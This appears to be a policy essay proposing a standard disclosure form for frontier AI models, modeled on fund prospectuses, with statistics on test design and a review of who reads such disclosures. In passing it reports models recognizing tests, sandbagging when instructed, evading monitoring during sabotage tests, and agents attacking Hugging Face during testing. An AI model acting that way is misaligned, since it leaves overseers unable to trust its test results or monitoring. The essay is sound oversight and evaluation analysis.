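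OpenAI's change log for the Astra card has six entries from the model's first 26 days. One corrects the model's scores on a set of health questions, because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. Some reword the discussion of how far to trust the alignment tests, which measure whether a model keeps to its users' and developer's intentions. A fund would have to send buyers a supplement to correct an error as material as a wrong score, but might leave minor rewording for its annual update. OpenAI deserves credit for dating every change, and a standard form should require it.

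A numerical trigger would leave less to the developer's judgment. Suppose a model fails 2% of 1,000 standard safety tasks, and the developer runs the tasks again after adjusting the model. If p is the failure rate and n the number of tasks, the difference between the two runs has a standard error of roughly

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

or 0.63 percentage points in this case. Chance alone would produce a difference of more than 1.2 points only about one time in twenty, so the form could require a new filing if the failure rate rose above 3.2%. With 10,000 tasks, a change of 0.4 points would be enough. The developer should compare each new result with the last one it filed. Otherwise it could make ten small changes, each just below the trigger, and never report the total.

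Developers also need a reason to rerun the tests, such as the registry proposal's rule that they confirm or correct every entry twice a year. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is stricter about the automation of AI research. It would have developers report on this automation to the government every quarter and disclose material changes within four business days. For the public form, it seems enough to require a new filing before each release, a prompt supplement after a material change and a check every six months.

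### Three layers

The body of the Astra card runs to more than 70 pages, according to OpenAI's table of contents. Even a committed reader skips much of such a document. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the next model's card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, explains that many passages have to be there in case something goes wrong but look exactly as one would expect. A standard form can address this as fund law does, by sorting facts into documents for different readers.

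A fact belongs in the two-page summary if it could change which model a customer buys or what the customer uses it for. It belongs in a confidential annex if publishing it would help attackers or competitors more than other readers. Everything else goes in the full system card.

| Subject | Two-page summary | Full system card | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supported and prohibited uses | Tests behind each supported use | |
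| Training | Date on which knowledge ends | Kinds and sources of data, range of computing power | Exact amounts, hardware, suppliers |
| Performance | Standard results | All results, with setups and numbers of attempts | Full records of sensitive tests |
| Dangerous capabilities | Level reached and remaining risk | Thresholds, reasoning, safeguards | Working attacks, unfixed weaknesses |
| Internal use | Date it began | Safeguards during internal use | Models not yet released |
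| Responsibility | Name of the officer | Who ran and reviewed the tests | Emergency contacts |

For every entry in the annex, the public documents should state what kind of information is missing and why, as Anthropic proposed. A regulator could then check whether the reason is genuine, and a reader would at least know that something is missing.

OpenAI already publishes a short layer, a safety overview that makes seven points about Astra. It opens with bad news, the model's dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its fifth point is that OpenAI's monitoring has become less reliable. But most of the overview compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Readers can't tell from this whether flags fell from 2,000 to 1,000 or from 20 to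 10, and they can't use it to compare Astra with Claude.

### Translating the fund items

A developer's statement of purpose limits very little, unlike a fund's investment objective, which restricts what the adviser may buy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model "for your hardest projects", which rules out no uses. The closest useful equivalent is a list of uses that the developer has tested and supports, followed by those it prohibits. A hospital could then check whether the developer supports using the model to read patients' notes.

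Holdings are harder to translate. Someone with a full list of a fund's securities can work out what the fund is worth, but nobody can work out how a model will behave from its training data and computing power. A regulator can still use this information to tell whether a model is over a legal threshold, and a customer may want to know whether the developer trained on licensed medical texts. The SEC would not let a fund report its holdings as "diverse securities", but the Astra card describes the model's training data only as "diverse datasets", which OpenAI filtered to reduce personal information, among other things.

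The more useful holdings to disclose are the product's components. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without the extra filters that protect the public version, but it ran the tests for users under 18 with the special protections for those users switched on. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who compares the two sets of results is comparing different products. The form should list each safeguard and state whether it was on in each test.

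GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, a token being a short piece of text such as part of a word. But when a request to Astra has more than 272,000 tokens of input, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. A request with 250,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output costs $2.40, while one with 300,000 tokens of input and the same output costs $5.40. Models also differ in how many tokens they use to finish a job, so the form needs to give the total cost in dollars of a few standard jobs, like the $10,000 example in a prospectus.

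A fund compares its returns with an index. OpenAI usually compares a new model with the one before it, which makes any model look good if its predecessor behaved badly. The baseline can also change, because OpenAI may have retested a later version of the old model. Human performance is a steadier standard, but for most AI safety tests nobody has measured how often an office worker falls for the same tricks. Once every developer files the same results, the form could show the median for all frontier models beside each figure, followed by the previous version's score on the same test.

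The disclosure should name a responsible officer, just as a fund prospectus names the portfolio managers. Anthropic and ARI both want developers to name someone. The officer should also sign a statement that the company has reported every run of each standard test. If chance moves a score by about 2 points from run to run, a developer that runs the test five times and publishes only the best result will overstate its score by 2.3 points on average.

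### Fixing the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. People can solve all of them. In September, ARC Prize, the organization behind the games, tested GPT-6 Astra on them in two setups and at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

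In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
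|---|---:|---:|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The same model therefore scored anywhere from 38.6% to 99.9%. In the standard setup, more effort raised the score and lowered the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. In the adapted setup, more effort made almost no difference to the score. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five of the published metrics were revised after the launch.

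By November the choice of setup could reverse a comparison between developers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a special setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize results showing that it scored 70.3% in the standard setup. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup. A buyer who saw only Astra's higher score would choose it over Fable, but would choose Fable if both models' standard scores were shown.

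OpenAI can fairly argue for the adapted score on the grounds that, if its customers' software also preserves the model's reasoning, the standard setup tests a weaker version of the model than they use. But the adapted score can't be compared with Fable's standard one, and Fable might also do better in a setup built for it. Fund regulators faced a similar choice with after-tax returns and prioritized comparability.

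The form should therefore print every model's standard score first. A second column could hold the best score the developer got in its own setup, with a description of the setup and the cost. Beside every result, the form would need to list the model version, the tools and memory it had, the reasoning effort, the time limit, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on.

The number of attempts matters most when a test records no failures. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. If a model has a true failure rate of p, its chance of passing n independent attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. So zero failures in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to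 about 3%, and zero in 10,000 with a rate of up to about 0.03%. A company that runs such tasks 100,000 times a month could have up to about 3,000 failures a month at the first rate and about 30 at the second.

For the same reason, the form should report failure rates instead of success rates. Astra raised OpenAI's score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it was, but the success rates make this improvement look small.

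### Why a catastrophic risk is not like a fee

An investor who ignores a fund's expense ratio loses their own money at a known rate. If someone ignores the chance that a model will help start an epidemic, the harm would fall on other people, would not be measured in dollars, and has no known rate.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year. But if the developer can honestly say only that the chance is between one in a million and one in a thousand, the expected loss could be anywhere from $10,000 to $10 million, and there is no record of past disasters to narrow the range. The figure also leaves out deaths, unless someone puts a price on them. And a customer paying $2.40 for a request bears almost none of the loss, so even a perfect estimate would give them little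 reason to buy a different model.

Developers now avoid such numbers and grade risk in words. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Anthropic's phrase describes how likely harm is. A reader who treats them as one scale will conclude that OpenAI's model is far more dangerous, which may or may not be true. The form should have separate columns for capability and for the risk that remains after safeguards.

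The thresholds between levels are also vague. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two experts could agree on the test results and still disagree about whether the number of systems counts as "many".

After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology tasks, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. In a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know how high a number would have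 changed it.

On the form, the developer would write down before testing which results would move the model to a higher level. The developer could still assign a higher or lower level than the results indicate, since no fixed test will cover every danger, but it would have to publish its reasons. ARI would similarly require developers to express their thresholds in terms of model behavior or test results.

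There is also a legal reason to ask developers about tests and decisions instead of predictions. Under American free-speech law, the government can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if this isn't too burdensome. Perault points to two cases in which a federal appeals court blocked California laws that went further. One law made companies give their opinion on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and the other made social media companies report on how they moderate content. Perault concludes that forcing developers to speculate about future harm would probably be unconstitutional. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in lighter rules, but the cases do limit what a law can require. A requirement to report results such as "The model failed 12 of 1,000 attempts, and our limit was 10" is much easier to defend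 in court than a requirement to make forecasts.

### Tests that models recognize or outgrow

A fund's portfolio doesn't change when an auditor examines it, but a model may behave better if it recognizes a test. Some models also write about how a grader will judge them while they work through a problem. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that this limits what its alignment results can show. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so without being caught.

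The form could ask developers to split their results. Suppose a model takes 1,000 safety tests and shows signs of recognizing 400 of them.

| Tests | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model shows signs of recognizing the test | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| No such signs | 600 | 18 | 3.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |

The headline rate is 2%, but 3% is probably the better guide because customers' tasks are real. Even 3% could be too low, because a model may recognize a test without writing about it, and OpenAI stresses that it can measure only what the model writes. The recognized tests might also have been easier. Tests built from ordinary work, like OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks, reduce the problem because they give the model less to recognize.

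Good tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests for hidden malicious instructions because recent models pass them nearly every time. It replaced an earlier set of safety questions with harder ones for much the same reason, and cautions that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. Changing tests this way makes sense for research, but in a standard disclosure it would let a developer drop a test just as a rival began to outscore it.

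An outside body should therefore choose the standard tests and replace them on a fixed schedule. For one year, developers would report results on both the old test and its replacement, as funds must when they change their main index. The body would also have to keep many of the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. ARC Prize already withholds some of its games from public release.

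OpenAI builds some of its harder tests from cases its earlier models got wrong, so error rates on those tests are much higher than customers will see. A hospital reading the summary needs a figure for typical use beside the one for difficult cases.

### Unreleased models and dangerous details

The AI Model Facts label and the registry both start when a developer releases a model. By then, the company may have been using it internally for some time. Soon after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI realized that Astra might reach the Critical level. It encrypted the model's files, restricted internal use at first, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules, all before the public had a system card.

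An unreleased model has no customers, so it doesn't need a summary, but it still needs an entry in the confidential annex. ARI's blueprint treats internal use as a form of deployment and applies the same safety standards to it. The entry could be due when employees first let the model act on the company's own systems. If the developer later releases the model, the summary would give the date internal use began. The public could then see how long each developer had used its most capable models internally before releasing them.

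Some safety findings are dangerous to publish in full. OpenAI discloses that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitoring when testers ask it to sabotage a task. Customers who rely on monitoring should know this, but they don't need the prompts the testers used. The public documents should describe the type of weakness, its severity and whether the developer has fixed it, while the annex holds the method. After fixing the weakness, the developer could publish more, much as funds publish their holdings after a delay, when the information is less useful to other traders. The regulator would have to secure the annex well, because a collection of every developer's unfixed weaknesses would be an obvious target for hackers.

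### A sample summary

This sample applies the form to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The purpose comes from the launch page. All other entries except the ARC-AGI-3 result come from the system card's overview and opening chapters. "Blank" marks a fact missing from those parts of the card.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | GPT-6 Astra, released September 3, 2026 |
| Officer responsible | Blank |
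| Purpose | Professional work, software, science and operating a computer |
| Knowledge ends | Blank |
| Training data | "Diverse datasets"; amounts and sources blank |
| Computing power for training | Blank |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-3, standard setup, maximum effort) | 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098; people can solve all of them |
| Failure to resist hidden malicious instructions | 0.21% in OpenAI's own test; figure for other developers' models blank |
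| Serious misbehavior in simulated coding work | About half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol; actual rate blank |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Critical |
| Risk remaining after safeguards | Described in words; no common scale |
| Reliability of monitoring | Worse than for GPT-5.6 Sol; the model can sometimes evade it when told to |
| Main safeguards | Monitoring whenever the model uses tools; stricter refusals for users flagged as high risk |
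| Internal use before release | Yes, restricted at first; start date blank |
| Latest correction | September 22, 2026: health scores |

OpenAI could fill several of the blanks in an afternoon, since it knows who is responsible, when internal use began and how much computing power it used. It may have good reasons to withhold the computing figure from the public. The entry would then read "in confidential annex" and give the reason. OpenAI can't fill the blanks in the test results alone, because a comparable figure for Claude's resistance to hidden instructions requires Anthropic to run the same test in the same setup.

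Until then, the developer should have to keep the row and leave it blank. OpenAI's overview has no gaps because the company chose the seven points after it had the results.

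## Deciding who the readers are and what they can do

A blank row on a disclosure form puts pressure on a developer only if someone notices it and can act on it. The people with the most to lose from a dangerous model may never have bought it, and the experts who understand the tests best have no power over its release. The drafter therefore has to ask whether each possible reader would read the form, whether they bear the harm, and what they could do.

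### Does mandated disclosure work?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure to ordinary people usually fail. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to state them properly, and people have to read them, understand them and change their decision. For example, if half of all buyers open a document, 40% of those understand the important line, and 30% of those act on it, the disclosure affects 6% of buyers.

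Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame much of this on quantity. A single document can contain more than a reader can absorb (the overload effect), and people receive too many disclosures to study them all (the accumulation effect). Shortening one document helps only with overload, and it may leave out the details that made the decision hard. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because they cost the government little and offend few people, so disclosure can take the place of a rule that would protect people better.

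The best-known case for the other side is *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. They agree that many disclosure laws achieve little, but argue that some work because the information becomes "embedded" in decisions. People see it when they are choosing, understand it quickly and have an alternative. The company then notices that it is losing customers and improves its product.

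One of their examples is Los Angeles County, where restaurants began posting hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. Diners could use a grade without reading an inspection report, and an early study found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. But Daniel Ho and two colleagues showed in 2019 that admissions had also fallen in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak before 1998 had made the later figures look good by comparison. The grades are still a good example of information people can use, but the fall in admissions is no longer good evidence that posting them prevents illness.

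The fund studies partly support both views. A shorter prospectus did not detectably change what people bought, but a table of fees led people who could easily switch funds to move some money. An AI disclosure form could likewise work for some groups of readers and not others.

| Reader | Likely to read it? | Bears the harm? | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Rarely | Bad answers, and the same share of a disaster as everyone else | Switch or cancel |
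| Business buyers | When the work is important | Lost money, lawsuits, harm to their own customers | Refuse, restrict uses, negotiate |
| Insurers | If they cover AI failures | Claims, up to the policy limit | Charge more, exclude risks, require safeguards |
| Investors | Mostly large ones | Losses up to the value of their shares | Sell, vote, sue |
| Independent evaluators | Yes | Only as members of the public | Criticize publicly, ask for changes |
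| Regulators | If they have the staff | Only as members of the public | Demand answers, impose fines |

### Consumers

Only about a third of the fund buyers in ICI's 2006 survey had consulted a prospectus, even though they were often investing their retirement savings. Someone choosing a chatbot for $20 a month has less reason to read a disclosure document. These documents would also accumulate quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a conscientious customer would have had to start reading again.

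Consumers suffer from wrong answers and can switch models in minutes, but one customer who leaves a risky developer does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

A consumer version of the form should be very short and appear inside the product. If a developer has not tested its model on questions about drug doses, it should tell customers when they ask one. This would follow Fung, Graham and Weil's advice, although people may learn to ignore a warning that appears too often.

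### Business buyers

A hospital has much better reasons to read the disclosure. It might use a model for years on thousands of patients, who can sue the hospital when something goes wrong. It can also make the reading part of someone's job.

Model cards, the shorter forerunners of today's system cards, provide some evidence on whether documentation affects such choices. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models available on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The cards may have attracted users, but developers of popular models also have more reason to write them.

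The cards often left out what a careful buyer would look for. About 74% described the model's training, but only 17% covered its limitations and 15% its evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Hugging Face's own user study had found that developers considered the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write.

Only 2% of the cards covered environmental impact, and software had written about 85% of those sections automatically while it built the model. Developers seem more willing to answer a question when a tool fills in the answer for them. A disclosure form could therefore draw its results directly from the test records, which would also make it harder to leave out a bad result.

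Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. A Hugging Face employee, who was one of the researchers, wrote detailed cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that did not get new cards:

Effect = change for models with new cards − change for models without them

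Weekly downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, and those in the comparison group by 2.4%, so the cards had no visible effect. Weekly downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with no clear change in the comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have held back the first batch. But they added the second batch only a week later, so its three weeks probably included Thanksgiving too. With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular could account for much of the 29%.

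Even a reliable increase in downloads would be hard to interpret. A card that explains how to install a model makes the model easier to use, whatever else the card contains, and an honest card for an unreliable model should reduce downloads. The experiment is also from 2022 and concerns models that anyone could download, so it is only weak evidence about how a hospital would choose between Astra and Claude today.

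Large buyers can negotiate, which fund investors can't. A hospital could copy the failure rate on the form into its contract and specify a refund if the true rate turns out to be higher. It would then not have to prove that the false figure had changed the price, a requirement that defeats many suits over fund prospectuses. A small clinic would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, but might benefit if larger customers had already improved them.

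A business buyer's interests still differ from those of the people it serves. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants saves money on every application, while a rejected applicant suffers most of the harm from a mistake and usually doesn't know which model made it.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers AI failures would be a more demanding reader, because it has to set a price based on the developer's answers. Suppose a hospital uses a model to process 200,000 notes a year, one error in twenty leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The developer reports that the model never failed its tests.

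| Test attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Errors a year | Claims a year | Cost a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 | 300 | $15 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 | 3 | $150,000 |

If two developers truthfully report zero failures but one ran far fewer tests, the insurer would charge a hospital using the less-tested model a far higher premium, or refuse to cover it. That gives developers a reason to run more tests, and gives the hospital a reason to prefer the better-tested model even if it understands only the premium.

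This works well for frequent, independent errors, but less well when one faulty update could cause claims at 500 hospitals on the same day. An insurer normally relies on only a few of its customers having a bad year at once, and here all of them could. It would need to know how many of its customers depend on the same model version, and the form can help with that only if it identifies versions precisely.

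Insurers also limit what they pay. If a policy covers losses up to $100 million, the insurer loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $100 million one. So its premium would reflect the chance of a disaster, but not the full size of the losses.

### Investors

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC so that it could sell shares to the public. It used Form S-1, which is for ordinary companies, while funds use Form N-1A. The document became public on October 26, and Anthropic reported its third-quarter results in a further filing on November 2.

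The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Reading it at 240 words a minute would take almost five hours. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported.

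The warning in Anthropic's S-1 may have little effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the warning is brief and that Anthropic plays down the danger considerably. Mowshowitz also describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate that nobody will read, with some parts that matter a great deal. Professional investors had other questions. Before the filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) wanted to know whether the founders would control the company and whether it had a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029.

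Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, raises the more basic objection that the filing covers job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions workers losing their skills. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. One entry concerns people in the Netherlands who had not chosen to use the algorithm that wrongly flagged them for fraud.

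Securities law produces this gap because its test is whether information is material to an investor. Courts weigh how likely an event is and how much it would affect the investment. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares.

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion. Dropping a safeguard would add $2 billion to its value but create a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs outsiders $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion. Even if the courts took everything the company had, its shareholders' expected loss would be only $500 million. On average, they would gain $1.5 billion, while society as a whole would lose $3 billion. An investor who holds a broad index fund would see this differently, because the disaster would also damage the other companies in the fund.

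The interests of shareholders and the public sometimes conflict. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Shareholders are at risk if the plan fails, but the public may be at greater risk if it succeeds before anyone knows how to control the result. Safety can also cost money. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei lists safety measures that he says were commercially very costly, including strong safeguards against biological misuse.

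Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, nevertheless want to base AI oversight on what is material to investors. They would copy the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires a listed company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to describe each year how it manages such risks. Companies would file separate reports on AI incidents and add an AI section to their annual reports, with data tags so that analysts could compare companies.

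Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 event reports that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model classified those with enough text as positive (4,952), negative (1,367) or neutral (1,121). Safety problems rarely appeared. Companies file many of these reports to announce contracts and results, so some of the positive tone is to be expected, but an investor would learn little from them about what had gone wrong.

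The proposal uses a materiality standard, which courts, auditors and boards already know how to apply. A developer can't escape it by training its model with slightly less computing power than a legal threshold. It also covers ordinary failures that California's law omits, such as a model that misprices loans. But an incident counts only if it meaningfully affects the developer's business. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer and the developer loses no customers and faces no lawsuit, it might reasonably decide that it has nothing to report.

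Until recently, the largest gap was that OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, did not have to file such reports. Strauss and colleagues partly blame a 2012 law that raised the threshold for mandatory registration from 500 shareholders to 2,000. Anthropic's decision to go public closes the gap for that company, but the others could stay private as long as they can raise enough money privately.

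Anthropic's shareholders will also have limited power to change what they read about. The founders hold a special class of shares that, in Mowshowitz's reading, lets them largely run the company indefinitely. Other investors can sell their shares or sue over a false statement.

Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. The statement would disclose who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A model disclosure form could include the same question, since outsiders can check the answer.

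### Independent evaluators

Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' arguments that the models are safe, would read any disclosure form closely. Their work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best available example of what an expert can learn from such a document, and of how much that depends on which version the expert sees.

The report is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes the main changes since the previous report. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer and users did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed for eleven months.

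Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the misalignment rating with eight claims. Simplified, most of them concern one of three factors:

Chance of catastrophe = chance that the model has harmful aims × chance that it is capable enough to act on them unnoticed × chance that the safeguards fail

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards.

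A buyer who sees only the word "low" can't tell that the rating may not hold for the next model. Suppose the three chances behind it are 10%, 1% and 50%, which multiply to a risk of 0.05%. If a new model is more capable and the middle figure rises to 20%, the risk becomes 1%, twenty times as high, even though the model's aims and the safeguards are no worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too.

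Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. When the risk really is low, the developer's methods give the answer "low" 95% of the time. When it is high, they still give the answer "low" 70% of the time. After reading "low", the reader should believe that the chance of a high risk is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 7.6%

The long report has barely changed the estimated chance that the risk is high. If the methods missed a high risk only 5% of the time, that chance would fall to 0.6%.

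Anthropic concedes in its list of limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognize tests more often than it believes. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on safety tests.

The METR reviewers had the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several embarrassing episodes in the public version, including one in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. But an equally expert reader who had only that version would still have been too confident in the monitoring.

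Withholding can have this effect even when a company has honest reasons for it. Examples in which a model got past the monitoring are the most useful to an attacker, and they also make the monitoring look bad. If a developer removes them and keeps the examples in which the monitoring caught the model, each redaction may be justifiable, but the document as a whole becomes misleading.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. The terms later improved. Since October 15, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

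Giving an evaluator more access does not always give the public more evidence. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

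METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An AI disclosure law should give every evaluator that right. It could also require the evaluator to state publicly whether the withheld material makes the risk look higher, lower or about the same. A one-word answer would reveal no secrets, and it would have corrected the public impression of Anthropic's monitoring.

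Evaluators influence developers mostly through persuasion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. When it published the review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Few fund investors could get a prospectus rewritten. But a developer can ignore a review or stop giving the evaluator access, and METR can't prevent a developer from releasing a model.

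Cotra doubts that the field is ready for auditors, because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. This is a strong argument for a form with fixed questions, but such a form can't supply the missing science. An auditor who confirms that a developer ran a poor test correctly may give people false confidence.

### Regulators

SEC staff already read what companies write about AI. In 2024, 56% of the 500 largest American companies named AI as a risk in their annual reports, and Strauss and colleagues cite research that found many of these passages superficial. In letters to companies about their AI disclosures, the staff consistently asked for more specifics, and a company trying to sell shares has a strong reason to answer.

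The SEC had Anthropic's draft for almost five months before the public saw it, which gave officials time to question it. No American official has the same duty to comment on a system card before a model goes on sale. So officials are more likely to question a weak sentence about Anthropic's chip suppliers before it is published than a weak sentence about whether its monitoring works.

The amount of reading would be manageable. If six developers each filed for eight model versions a year, and a small team needed two weeks for each filing, two teams could cover all 48. By comparison, the SEC has to deal with thousands of funds. Finding people who can judge the tests would be harder, since the developers want to hire them too.

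Regulators bear no more of the harm than anyone else, but it is their job to consider people who are not customers or shareholders, such as people hacked by an AI agent. They can demand records and seek fines, and the bills now before Congress would also let them block a model. They may still do nothing because they are cautious, short of staff or sympathetic to the companies they deal with every day.

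METR understood the weaknesses in Anthropic's report but could not make the company fix them. The officials who might have that power would not normally see the internal version. A disclosure law could require that the evaluator's full review be sent to the regulator. If the evaluator found that a report did not support its conclusion, the regulator would have 30 days to require a correction or explain publicly why it had not.

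## Testing the form before and after adoption

A regulator should test whether the disclosure form works before requiring every developer to fill it in, and again afterward. According to the SEC's *Request for Comment on Fund Retail Investor Experience and Disclosure* (2018), disclosure should help investors find what they need, understand it and use it to decide. AI models can also harm people who never chose to use them, so a regulator needs to know whether the form changes how developers behave.

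### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Evidence before adoption | Evidence after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the document | Clicks by buyers who are free to ignore it | Share of business customers who open it before signing |
| They understand it | Factual questions | The same questions, put to a sample of customers |
| They use it in a choice | The model they pick when money is at stake | Switching, restricted uses, new contract terms |
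| The developer changes its conduct | None from a short trial | Failure rates in outside tests, time taken to fix weaknesses |

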